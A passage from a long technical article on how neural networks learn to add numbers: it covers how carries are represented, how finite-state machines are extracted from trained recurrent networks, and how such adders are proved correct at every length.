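For 0111 + 0001, the sum T is 8, and the sine for bit 3 is about −0.2, so the bit is 1. For 0111 + 0000, T is 7 and the sine is about +0.2, so the bit is 0. The trained units produce rougher waves, with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. The later layers combine these waves and push the results towards −1 or +1. When Primozic replaced the first layer's function with an ordinary sine, the network learned much the same solution.

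The method doesn't use a carry, so there is none to find in the network. It also works only at a fixed width, because every input bit has its own weight and a ninth bit would need new weights. Wider sums need more precision, since the sine for the top bit can be as close to zero as 0.012 in an 8-bit sum and 0.0000000007 in a 32-bit sum. The sine is closest to zero for totals next to a point where the bit changes, such as 127 and 128, and these include sums with long carries. A network that fails on long carries may therefore be using this method instead of carrying.

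Primozic reports perfect accuracy on 32,385 input combinations and describes these as all the possible ones. But there are 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, or 32,896 if order does not matter. Some first-layer weights also differ in sign between the two numbers, so the network is not guaranteed to give the same answer for x + y and y + x.

### Totals and circles in language models

Qwen3-4B seems to compute the carry from the weighted total described in the section on transformers, in which each column counts for a tenth as much as the one above it. The carry is this total rounded down, and it can be as large as 2 when three numbers are added. Wen and colleagues found that the model's off-by-one errors cluster where the total is close to 1 or 2. This pattern would be expected if the model estimated the total with random noise that has a standard deviation of about 0.05, then rounded the estimate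 down.

To test this, they pushed the last layer's activity from its average for one carry towards its average for the next. This changed the digit, and a smaller push was enough when the activity was already near the boundary. They also tried to correct the model's digits with probes. They got 96.0% of digits right with the true carry and a probe for the column's own total, but 90.5% with the true total and a probe for the carry, so the carry is the weaker part.

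If this explanation is right, the model should be wrong nearly half the time when it adds two numbers with a run of two or more columns that each total 9. Such a run leaves the weighted total very close to 1 whether or not a carry comes in, so noise of 0.05 would hide most of the difference. This prediction would need its own test, because the noise level comes from sums of three numbers.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the language model Llama 3.1 8B stores numbers as positions on circles. The model represents 17, for example, by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. These are 1, 2, 7 and 17, and each is a point on its own circle. A group of neurons in layer 18 adds two numbers separately on each circle. For 6 + 8, the results are 0 on the circle for 2, 4 on the circle for 5 and 4 on the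 circle for 10. Together with the circle for 100, they identify 14.

The same neurons help answer questions about dates. When asked for the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, computes 14 and turns that into February. When Goodfire changed the positions on the circles, the model's answer changed to match, which is evidence that the model uses them. But Goodfire had to make the signals many times larger than normal to get this effect, so they call the account incomplete.

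The post builds on several earlier studies, including *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In that paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models store numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. Circles, like Primozic's waves, give the last digit of a sum without a carry. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle that repeats every 100. The results for small numbers also do not show how a model carries between the parts of a long number.

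### Whether the procedure is unique

Two networks can learn different procedures from the same data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59, a task without columns or carries. The two main procedures they found both place the numbers a and b on a circle, at angles α and β.

The Clock procedure adds the angles, using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

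This requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The Pizza procedure instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. That point lies on a line through the centre at the angle (α + β)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|. The network can calculate the sum from the line and the distance, using absolute values in place of multiplication. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the halfway point is close to the centre, so its direction is hard to determine. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the procedure and combine their results.

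Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention changed which of the two procedures it learned, and some networks learned neither. Finding the Clock procedure in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network uses it.

A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, the sum bit of a column with no incoming carry. It was small enough for them to list the possible explanations:

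- They found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent readings as logic gates.
- They took two different ways of building XOR from simpler gates and found 159 ways of matching them to the network, all with perfect scores on swapping tests. Both ways of building XOR had perfect matches.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median was 38 with two units per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

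Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Swapping tests need a map between the network's activity and the variables of the proposed procedure. If the map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions one can match any network perfectly to any procedure for its task. One assumption is that different inputs leave different activity in the network. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activity and compute the procedure's variables from it. In one experiment, language models with random weights scored 100% on swapping tests for a grammatical task that they could not do.

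The usual reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues note that their result does not apply to linear maps, such as the learned directions in *PLOT*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines a network as implementing a procedure only relative to a stated class of maps. Allowing only linear maps is reasonable for a carry, because a linear map can separate two states but has little power to add numbers. But this restriction may exclude the true explanation. The same paper cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate.

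Testing explanations on new cases narrows the choice further. *PLOT* tests its swaps on sums that were not used to find the directions. A stricter test for an adder would be to find the carry using short chains, then swap it in the middle of long ones. A map that computed the carry from traces of recent columns would probably fail this test. Several explanations may still pass, but one that predicts the effect of every swap is useful even if another predicts them equally well. Méloux and colleagues discuss this practical view as one possible response to their results.

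### Predicting failures

Inspection is most useful when it reveals a limit that the test sums did not reach. The three heads in Quirke and Barez's transformer can look back only two columns, so a longer chain must cause errors. In the single-unit carry from the section on training, the weight w = 0.9 shows that the carry will fade over a long run of propagating columns, even if the network has got every random sum right. In both cases, inspection also shows that the sums to test are those with long carry chains.

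An explanation can predict where a network fails without predicting its exact output. The three-head account predicts that Quirke and Barez's network will output 0001 for 555 + 446, with only the thousands digit wrong. Quirke and colleagues later reported its output as 0901, with the hundreds digit wrong too. That output is consistent with a simpler network that checks only whether the next lower column creates a carry by itself.

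An explanation of a model's errors gains further support when a fix based on it works. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, 2025) traced errors on long decimal sums in the language model Mistral-7B to attention heads that do not attend to the whole sequence. Intervening while the model was running raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%, which shows that the heads matter, although most answers were still wrong.

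### Small errors in an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues define precisely when an explanation of a network is accurate. They divide the network and the explanation into matching steps and allow an error rate ε. For inputs drawn from some distribution, each step of the explanation must agree with the network with probability at least 1 − ε, and so must the steps taken together. Replacing part of the network with the matching part of the explanation must also leave the output unchanged with at least that probability. The steps have to be checked together because small errors can add up, as bit errors do over a long answer.

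This definition suits explanations in general, but like a random test, it can miss rare errors. Suppose a recurrent network loses only the carries that pass through 20 or more columns. It still gets nearly all random 100-bit sums right, and the two-state adder correctly describes every step of those sums. Palumbo and colleagues' definition would therefore rate "it is a two-state adder" as an excellent explanation, with ε around 0.00002, even though the network fails when adding one to a number whose bits are all ones.

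One can reasonably say that a network carries even if it sometimes loses a carry. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses networks that almost match a simple procedure, and allows that the simple description may explain more than an exact one that lists every exception. Under the simple description, a lost carry is a mistake in which the network's state represents "no carry" when there should be one. Strictly speaking, though, the network implements the description with the exceptions. To show that an adder has no exceptions, one would have to check that every state it can reach represents the right carry, and that each of the four possible columns of input bits leads from that state to one that also represents the right carry. Swapping and removal test only a sample of those states.

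## Extracting a finite-state machine and comparing it with the adder

A machine with only a few states can be checked completely. Extraction turns a trained network into such a machine by treating hidden states that behave alike as a single state. Comparing the extracted machine with the two-state adder takes a few dozen steps and shows whether the machine is correct at every length. This result applies to the network only if the network behaves like the machine on every input.

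### From hidden states to a table

For a recurrent network that reads one column at a time, from the lowest up, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on many sums. For each column, record the hidden state before it, the two input bits, the bit written and the hidden state after it.
2. Put hidden states that lie close together into one group. Each group becomes a state of the machine.
3. For each group and each of the four possible columns, look up which bit the network wrote and which group it reached. If members of a group disagree, the group is too coarse and you have to split it.
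4. Merge states that write the same bits whatever columns follow.
5. Compare the result with the two-state adder.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically extracted a finite-state machine from a recurrent network that adds ten-bit numbers. The 10,000 hidden states they recorded formed four tight clusters. These match the states of the four-state adder, because the network computes each output bit from the hidden state alone. The table labels the clusters P, Q, R and S, and each entry gives the bit written and the next state.

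| State | Carry | Latest sum bit | Column 00 | Column 01 or 10 | Column 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0, P | 1, Q | 0, R |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0, P | 1, Q | 0, R |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1, Q | 0, R | 1, S |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1, Q | 0, R | 1, S |

The rows for P and Q have the same entries, so starting from either state gives the same output in every later column. The same is true of R and S. Merging P with Q and R with S leaves one state for "no carry" and one for "carry", with exactly the transitions of the two-state adder.

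Michaud and colleagues then turned the table into a program. Their software tried all 24 ways of labelling the four clusters with two bits and kept the labelling that gave the shortest code. The program computes the new sum bit as the XOR of the carry and the two input bits, and sets the new carry to 1 if their total is greater than 1. The researchers used Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to show that the program adds any binary numbers. The proof does not cover the network, which might behave differently from the program on longer numbers.

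Extraction can also fail on a network that passes its tests. The same software produced no correct program for addition in bases 3 to 7, even though a network had reached 100% accuracy on every task Michaud and colleagues included. In some of their other tasks, noise in the hidden states caused a few wrong entries in the table, and the search for a simple formula then failed.

### Comparing two machines

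One can compare an extracted machine with the two-state adder by running them side by side. The search keeps a list of state pairs, beginning with the starting states, here (P, 0). From each pair on the list, both machines take one step on each of the four columns. If they write different bits, the columns read so far form a sum that the extracted machine gets wrong. If they write the same bit, the pair of states they reach goes on the list, unless it is already there. The search ends when no new pairs appear.

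For the four-state machine above, the list has only the pairs (P, 0), (Q, 0), (R, 1) and (S, 1). Checking each pair with all four possible columns takes 16 steps, and the machine and the adder write the same bit in every step. Longer sums go through only these same four pairs, so the machine is correct at every length. A machine with n states needs at most 8n steps. The W-method needs 112 sums for a machine with up to four states, because it can use only the written bits, not the states.

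Now suppose the table has one wrong entry. In state S, column 10 leads to P instead of R. The bit written is still 0, which is right, but the carry is gone. The search finds this sequence:

| Column | Faulty machine goes to | Two-state adder goes to | Bit from faulty machine | Bit from adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | P | 0 | 0 | 1 |

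These columns form the sum 0111 + 0011, or 7 + 3. The right answer is 1010, but the faulty machine outputs 0010. A search that tries shorter sequences first finds a shortest possible counterexample.

Adding 1 to a number made up of all ones does not expose this fault at any width, because the machine enters R after the first column and stays there for the rest of the chain, so it never reaches S. Swapping the numbers in 0111 + 0011 does not expose it either, because column 01 still works.

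The next step is to run the counterexample on the network itself. If the network also outputs 0010, the error is real. If it outputs 1010, the error came from the extraction, and step 2 needs finer groups.

### How to group hidden states

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to match the language's finite-state machine. This gives some reason to expect the hidden states to form clusters, but the proof does not provide a way to find them.

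In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a state. With two intervals per unit and 50 units, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations. Another common method, k-means clustering, sorts the recorded states into k groups, but someone has to choose k in advance. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried both methods on networks that recognise sets of strings. The interval method often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing. With up to 100 clusters, k-means failed to extract a usable machine from networks trained on matched brackets.

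A group can also hide a gradual change, which is a more serious problem for an adder. One example is the single-unit carry with w = 0.9 from the section on training. In a sample of random sums, nearly all carries end before they fade too much to affect the written bit. Grouping the hidden values by sign then gives a perfect two-state adder, although the network loses long carries. The sample should therefore include long carry chains, and it is worth checking whether the values within a group depend on how far the carry has travelled.

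Majority voting hides exceptions in a similar way. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* takes the most common transition for each group and symbol, and uses a further procedure that splits states to resolve conflicts. This suits its purpose of building accurate transducers, but when checking a network, a transition that differs from the majority may be the error one is looking for.

Adding noise during training can make the groups tighter. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained recurrent networks with 20 units on several tasks, including addition in bases 2 and 4 with paired digits. During training, they added random noise to each unit's total input before applying tanh. The tanh curve is steep where its output is near 0 and almost flat where its output is near −1 or +1, so a unit receiving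 noise can give a steady output only near −1 or +1. The noise was proportional to the unit's previous value, so unneeded units could stay at 0.

All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training and validation data. In the base-4 adder, only six of the 20 units were active, and the hidden states formed 14 compact clusters. Only one unit fed back into the next step, so it presumably held the carry, which is all the next step needs from the previous one.

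Oliva and Lago-Fernández also pushed the hidden state away from a cluster and let the network keep running. The state returned to the right clusters within a few steps. This test is useful for an adder because a fading carry would not recover. Their detailed results are for a language task, though, and they tried only a sample of pushes and inputs.

### Extraction by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues avoided choosing the groups in advance by using L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from membership and equivalence queries. For each membership query, the program feeds the trained network a string and checks whether the network accepts it. The method applies to an adder if each string is a sequence of columns and the answer is the last bit written.

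On a correct adder, L* first queries single columns, and the network writes 0 for 00 and 11 and 1 for 01 and 10. A few more queries fit the same pattern, so L* first proposes a two-state machine that writes a XOR b and ignores carries. An equivalence query then has to produce a counterexample, such as 01 + 01, where the network writes 10 and the proposed machine writes 00. After that, L* also checks which bit follows each state when the next column is 00. This splits both states according to whether there is a carry, and the second proposal is the four-state adder.

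The equivalence query is the hard part. Besides the undecidability result mentioned earlier, Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that comparing a recurrent language model exactly with a finite-state machine takes exponential time in the worst case, even when the comparison covers only a finite set of strings.

Weiss and colleagues therefore approximated the query. Their program divides the space of hidden states into regions, at first very coarsely, and treats the regions as the states of a second machine. It explores this machine and the proposal from L* in parallel. When the two conflict, it runs the network on the strings involved. The program gives L* a counterexample if the proposal was wrong, but if the regions were wrong, it splits one of them in two and starts again.

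Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network. Finding none doesn't prove the network is always right, because the program continues from each region only once, starting with the first hidden state that reaches it. If a carry has faded slightly but is still in the same region as a new carry, the program stops following it and can miss the point where it disappears.

The method extracted the right machine for each of seven small standard test languages in under two seconds. It also found errors in networks that had passed ordinary tests. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method found within seconds that the network accepted the invalid address "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. None of these networks added numbers, but a missed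 long carry in an adder is as hard to find by random sampling as these errors.

### Rounding the hidden values while the network runs

An extracted machine can differ from the network because the network's hidden values are continuous and can drift. Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, removed the drift with activation binning, which rounds each value after every step to one of N equally spaced values, or bins. For a tanh unit with N = 3, the bins are −1, 0 and +1. Robinson trained the network without rounding, then started with two bins and added more until the rounded network was at least as accurate on validation data as the original.

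The single-unit carry shows why this can help. With w = 0.9, a carry stored as 1 becomes tanh(0.9), about 0.72, after one propagating column. Rounding to three bins restores it to 1, so the carry survives any number of columns. With w = 0.5, the carry becomes about 0.46 and rounds to 0. The network then loses the carry after one column, and a very short test would show the error.

Robinson trained networks on binary numbers of 8 to 20 bits, entered as paired columns, and tested them on 900-bit numbers. A Neural GPU was 97% accurate on random sums and 98.5% accurate on sums with long carries. With binning, it reached 100% on both. A network with a separate memory and movable read and write heads reached 100% on both with or without binning.

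Extraction could be complete for a binned recurrent adder that keeps everything in its hidden state. A program would try all four columns from the initial state, then do the same from each new rounded state until it found no more. Since the rounded state and the column determine the next rounded state, the resulting table would describe the running network itself, and the pair search could then prove that network correct. This works only if there are few enough reachable states to list.

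Robinson did not attempt such a proof, and his networks also store information outside a fixed hidden state, but he counted the distinct states they used on sampled inputs. In the network with movable heads, the count stayed constant as the numbers got longer. In the binned Neural GPU, the number of distinct values a single cell took grew exponentially with length, for both addition and another task. If that continued, the cells would eventually run out of values and the network would fail, despite its perfect score at 900 bits. Robinson notes that the count might instead level off.

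### Training a controller on a grid

Papazov and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, provide the fullest case of extraction followed by proof. They introduced their networks in a 2025 workshop paper and added extraction and proofs in 2026. Each network acts as a controller on an unbounded grid, like those in the section on finite testing, rather than reading paired columns.

For training, a hand-built controller, the correct 11-state one from that section, adds some short numbers, and the network learns from its traces. Each entry in a trace gives the symbol read, the symbol written and the move. For 11+1, the trace begins like this:

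| Read | Write | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 1 | right |
| + | + | left |
| 1 | 1 | down |
| blank | + | up |

The last entry places the marker that shows which digit to add to next. The trace leaves out the hand-built controller's internal state. The network must learn to keep a state of its own, because the same symbol requires different actions at different times. For example, the controller moves right on the first two 1s and down on the third. Earlier work on recursive programs used fuller traces that also marked where each subroutine began and ended.

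The network is a differentiable finite-state transducer. It has a hidden state h and three matrices for each symbol x that it can read:

- new hidden state: hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- scores for the symbols to write: B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁
- scores for the moves: C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

The controller writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. There is no tanh or other activation function. For binary addition, h has 11 numbers, and the whole network has 891 parameters.

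Any finite-state transducer fits this form. For the two-state adder, let h be (1, 0) when there is no carry and (0, 1) when there is one. The matrix for column 11 is [0 0; 1 1], with the semicolon separating the two rows, and it turns either state into (0, 1). The matrix for column 00 is [1 1; 0 0], which turns either state into (1, 0). The matrix for a propagating column is [1 0; 0 1], which leaves the state unchanged.

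Trained matrices rarely look this simple. If one replaces every h by Rh, for some invertible matrix R, and adjusts the other matrices to match, the network behaves the same, but its states are no longer visible as single 1s and have to be recovered. Networks of this general type may be well suited to that recovery. Mali, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, could extract finite-state machines more often from second-order recurrent networks, which also multiply the hidden state by an input-dependent matrix, than from ordinary recurrent networks.

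### Tests up to 5,000 digits

In the workshop paper, the binary adder learned from 20 traces with numbers of at most three digits. It made no errors on numbers of up to 3,850 digits, where the test ran out of memory. The training set was designed to include every pair of three-digit numbers in which each number repeats a single digit, the same kind of pair used in the stricter test.

A year later, Papazov and colleagues used 25 traces, from the four pairs of one-digit numbers and 21 random pairs with up to three digits each. They no longer deliberately included repeated-digit pairs. They processed long traces in pieces, which allowed tests at 5,000 digits. At each test step, the network reads the symbol from the hand-built controller's trace and has to choose the same symbol to write and the same move as the controller. A network that matches every step would have produced the whole trace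 by itself, provided its arithmetic rounds the same way.

They trained an ordinary recurrent network and a GRU, each with a hidden state of 32 numbers, on the same kind of traces. They tested each network every 100,000 training updates, and the table shows when each first passed at 5,000 digits.

| Network | Parameters | Ten random pairs | Also all repeated-digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer | 891 | 200,000 updates | 400,000 updates |
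| Ordinary recurrent network | 1,513 | 100,000 updates | 100,000 updates |
| GRU | 3,977 | 500,000 updates | 900,000 updates |

All three networks passed both tests after a million updates, so the result does not depend on the transducer's special form. Two of the three needed more training to pass the repeated-digit test than the random one. When the GRU first passed on random pairs, it could handle repeated digits only up to a length of 526. Between 200,000 and 300,000 updates, the length the transducer could handle on random pairs temporarily fell from 5,000 to 1,258. These are single runs with different settings, so they don't show which design is most reliable.

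Papazov and colleagues tried transducers with 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17 hidden numbers. All except the smallest passed both tests, so the hidden state did not need to match the hand-built controller in size.

### Extraction by distance and by annealing

Papazov and colleagues recovered a discrete controller in two ways. The first groups hidden states by distance. They let the trained network add 100 pairs of numbers of up to ten digits by itself and recorded its hidden states. Their program then connected any two hidden states less than ε apart, and each connected set became one state of the machine.

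The program then looks for conflicts. If members of a set read the same symbol but write different symbols or make different moves, ε is too large, so the program halves it and starts again. If they write the same symbol and make the same move but end up in different sets, the program merges those sets and checks again. A single conflicting step in the sample is enough to reject a grouping, because the program never takes a majority vote.

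For binary addition, ε = 0.5 worked, and the extracted machine had 23 states, or 22 after merging. That is twice as many as the hand-built controller has, partly because the merging rule is strict. The extracted machine has no entry for a symbol that the network never read in a given state, and the program merges two states only if the same entries are missing from both. For example, the first cell never holds a plus sign, because the first number has at least one digit. The extracted machine therefore keeps one state for the first digit and another for later digits, while the hand-built controller uses one state for both.

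The second method needs a variant of the transducer in which every column of the matrices A, B and C contains probabilities that add up to 1. The hidden state is then a set of probabilities over possible states. After ordinary training, Papazov and colleagues continued for 5,000 updates with a penalty on each set of probabilities p:

penalty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

The penalty is 0.5 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.18 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one of them is 1. They gradually increased its weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, which they call annealing. By the end, the largest probability in each column was above 0.9999998. Rounding it to 1 and the others to 0 gives a discrete controller, which had 17 states after merging.

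### The eight proofs

Papazov and colleagues proved eight extracted controllers correct, for five tasks. Four of the tasks are addition and multiplication in binary and in decimal. The fifth is a universal controller, which reads the description of any binary Turing machine from the grid and runs that machine. The annealing method covers only three of the tasks because training the probability version failed on decimal arithmetic. The table gives the number of states in each controller and the number of individual steps that its proof checks.

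| Task | By distance: states | By distance: checks | By annealing: states | By annealing: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22 | 50 | 17 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 61 | 130 | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | 52 | 266 | – | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 182 | 1,509 | – | – |
| Universal controller | 44 | 160 | 28 | 162 |

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments. Programs check the finite lists of steps.

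The pair search from the start of this section is not enough here, because what a controller reads next depends on what it has written. No general method can compare controllers on an unbounded grid, so the proofs rely on properties specific to each task.

For binary addition, let the first number have the value A, and let the second have n digits b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, from the lowest up. The first part of the proof concerns the hand-built controller. After it has dealt with k digits of the second number, the grid always looks like this:

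- In place of the first number there is a number with the value Cₖ = A + b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹bₖ₋₁.
- The marker is in the row below, under the place worth 2ᵏ.
- The plus sign has not moved, and the n − k unused digits of the second number follow it.
- All other cells are blank.

This is true at the start, when k = 0 and C₀ = A. In each round the controller adds the digit bₖ to the digit above the marker. If both are 1, it writes 0 and moves left, turning 1s into 0s until it reaches a 0 or a blank cell, which it turns into 1. This increases the number by 2ᵏ. The controller then moves the marker one place to the left, and the description holds for k + 1. After n rounds, the number is A plus the second number. For 1011 + 0110 (11 + 6 in decimal), the values from C₀ to C₄ are 11, 11, 13, 17 and 17.

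The second part divides the hand-built controller's run into 27 phases and lists the symbols the controller can read in each. A phase is one of the controller's states together with some information about its position. For example, the digit the controller picks up is always n + 1 cells to the right of the marker. Because n + 1 is at least two, the first two cells the controller reads on its way back along the lower row must be blank. Facts like this show that the list covers every possible run.

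The third part matches each phase with states of the extracted controller. For the 22-state controller, there are 28 pairs and 50 combinations of a pair and a possible symbol. In each combination, both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move and reach another pair on the list. Since both start on the same grid, they behave identically for any number of moves and stop at the same time. The missing entries in the extracted controller don't affect the result because no valid sum leads to them.

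The extracted controller performs the carry in state 18. When it reads a 1 in that state, it writes 0, moves left and stays in state 18. It can repeat this step any number of times, so the length of a carry chain makes no difference.

Papazov and colleagues proved that both extracted controllers add every pair of binary numbers correctly, including pairs of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros. Both controllers take the same steps as the hand-built controller throughout. This result is much stronger than the 5,000-digit tests, but it applies only to the discrete controllers. Papazov and colleagues did not extract controllers from the ordinary recurrent network or the GRU.

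### From the extracted controller to the network

To apply the proofs to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need one further assumption for each method of extraction.

For extraction by distance, they assume that further runs of the network would leave the extracted graph of states and transitions unchanged. The network would then always take the same steps as the extracted controller. In the binary addition experiment, the graph stopped changing after the fourth of the 100 sums, which is good evidence that the sample was large enough for short numbers. But no number in the sample had more than ten digits, so a slow drift of the hidden state might not show. The assumption is also close to what one would like to prove, that the network never leaves the graph.

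The 5,000-digit tests make a large drift less likely, but they multiplied the matrices in parallel groups, whereas the extraction ran the network one step at a time. The two orders give the same result in exact arithmetic but can round differently on a computer, so a guarantee for one may not hold for the other.

For annealing, the assumption concerns leakage, which is the distance between the network's hidden state and the state it should be in. If the hidden state should be (0, 1, 0) but is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the leakage is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04. Let ε now be an upper limit on the leakage, for all sums and at every step. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when there is no leakage, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. The network always chooses the right action if

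μ > ε + 2ρ

Leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε, because all the entries in B and C are between 0 and 1. Rounding can lower the right score by ρ and raise a wrong one by ρ.

After annealing, μ is almost 1, so the network can tolerate a lot of leakage at any one step. It is harder to show that the leakage never builds up. In the worst case, each step loses 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability still on the right state. The condition fails once the right state has lost about half its probability, since the leakage includes both what that state has lost and what the others have gained. Ignoring rounding, that takes about 5.8 million steps. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 1s takes 50 million steps, and the number of steps grows with the square of the length, so this simple bound covers such sums only up to about 1,700 digits.

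The real leakage may stay much smaller, because some symbols remove it. In the two-state adder, for example, a column of 11 leads to "carry" from either state, so any probability on the wrong state moves to the right one. Leakage would build up only over a run of columns that propagate the carry. Papazov and colleagues did not prove such a limit for their trained networks. They present both assumptions as supported by experiment, and the networks' correctness still depends on them. Someone who only needs exact sums can avoid the question by running the extracted controller instead of the network.

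## Proving the trained network correct

A proof that a recurrent adder is correct at every length usually uses an invariant, a condition on the hidden state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The condition must also guarantee the right output bit at each step. The proof then covers numbers of any length, because each extra column adds just one step. For an adder, the natural condition is that the hidden state lies in one region whenever the true carry is 0 and in another whenever it is 1. Such a proof applies to the network's own weights, unlike the proofs in the previous section, which apply to machines extracted from a network.

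### An adder with one hidden unit

Take a network whose hidden state is a single number h, starting at 0. For each column it computes

- s = a + b + h
- h′ = sigmoid(k(s − 1.5)), the next hidden state
- s − 2h′, which counts as an output of 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k sets how steeply. If the rise were a sudden jump, h would always be 0 or 1 and the formulas would perform ordinary column addition. Anselmi's argument that an adder needs two hidden units assumes that the output depends only on the hidden state. It does not apply here because this output also depends on the current column.

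Let k = 10 and suppose h is within 0.1 of the true carry. The table covers all eight combinations of carry and column, because columns 01 and 10 give the same numbers.

| Carry in | a + b | s | h′ | s − 2h′ | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | below 0.000001 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 1.1 | 0.006 to 0.018 | 0.98 to 1.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 to 2.1 | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
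| 1 | 0 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.89 to 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 to 2 | 0.982 to 0.994 | −0.07 to 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.9 to 3 | above 0.999999 | 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the output falls on the right side of 0.5, and h′ is within about 0.018 of the true carry. The next column therefore also starts with h within 0.1 of the carry, and so does every later one, which proves the network correct at every length.

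The proof also holds on a real computer. An error would have to move h by about 0.08 in one step to break the condition, and 32-bit rounding errors are around a ten-millionth. Rounding errors can't build up either, because each step only requires h to be within 0.1 of the carry.

### When the carry fades

In a propagating column, s = 1 + h. If we write v = 2h − 1, so that v is near 1 with a carry and near −1 without one, the update becomes

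v′ = tanh(kv/4)

This is the single-unit carry from the section on training, with w = k/4, so the carry lasts only if k is above 4.

With k = 3, v shrinks by at least a quarter in every propagating column. In exact arithmetic it never reaches 0, so its sign would always give the right carry. But 32-bit numbers near 1.5 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, and after 51 propagating columns, s differs from 1.5 by less than that. Whether s still holds any information about the carry then depends on how the computer rounds.

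This network fails much sooner, because its output depends on more than the sign. In 15 + 1, the carry passes through three columns and h falls to 0.618. The next column, which holds two 0s, gives 0.618 − 2 × 0.066 = 0.486, which counts as 0, so the network loses the top bit. A small random test would find this fault.

The error in a network with k = 3.9 is harder to find. Its carry fades slowly, and the first wrong bit appears only after a carry has passed through 42 columns. About three in a trillion random 100-bit sums contain such a carry. With k = 4.1, h stays at or above 0.63 when there is a carry and at or below 0.37 when there is none, so a table like the one above proves the network correct at every length. The two networks differ only in k, by about 5%, and no practical random test would distinguish them.

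Rounding h to 0 or 1 after every column removes the problem. The hidden state then has only two possible values, so checking the eight combinations of state and column is a complete proof. Even the network with k = 3 passes, because its h′ is always within 0.19 of the true carry when h is exactly 0 or 1. Robinson's activation binning, described in the previous section, applies the same idea to larger networks.

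Anselmi gives an example of a network that is exact on paper but has no margin for error. It has three tanh units, one of which holds the carry and follows the rule

h₁′ = tanh(2(a + b) + h₁ − 2)

In a propagating column this is tanh(h₁), which has the same sign as h₁ but is closer to zero. The network adds every pair of numbers correctly in exact arithmetic if its output weights use the exact values of tanh 2 and tanh 4. If those weights are set to 1 or −1 instead, a column of two 0s gives the wrong bit once the carry has shrunk below about 0.038, which takes roughly 1,000 propagating columns. Anselmi repairs the network by raising the recurrent weights from 1 to 1.3 and shifting two constants by 0.03, which stops the carry from shrinking to zero.

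### Intervals for a trained two-unit network

Anselmi also applied this kind of proof to a trained network. It has two tanh units and learned from all 256 pairs of four-bit numbers. He replaced ordinary cross-entropy with what he calls a repulsive dead-zone loss, which is zero when the network gives the right bit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. The loss penalises lower probabilities as usual, and higher ones to stop the weights from growing without limit. The training loss reached zero after 8,717 passes through the data.

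He then rounded the weights by hand to simple values such as 0.25 and 3.5. In the resulting network, the old hidden state affects the new one only through the combination Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂:

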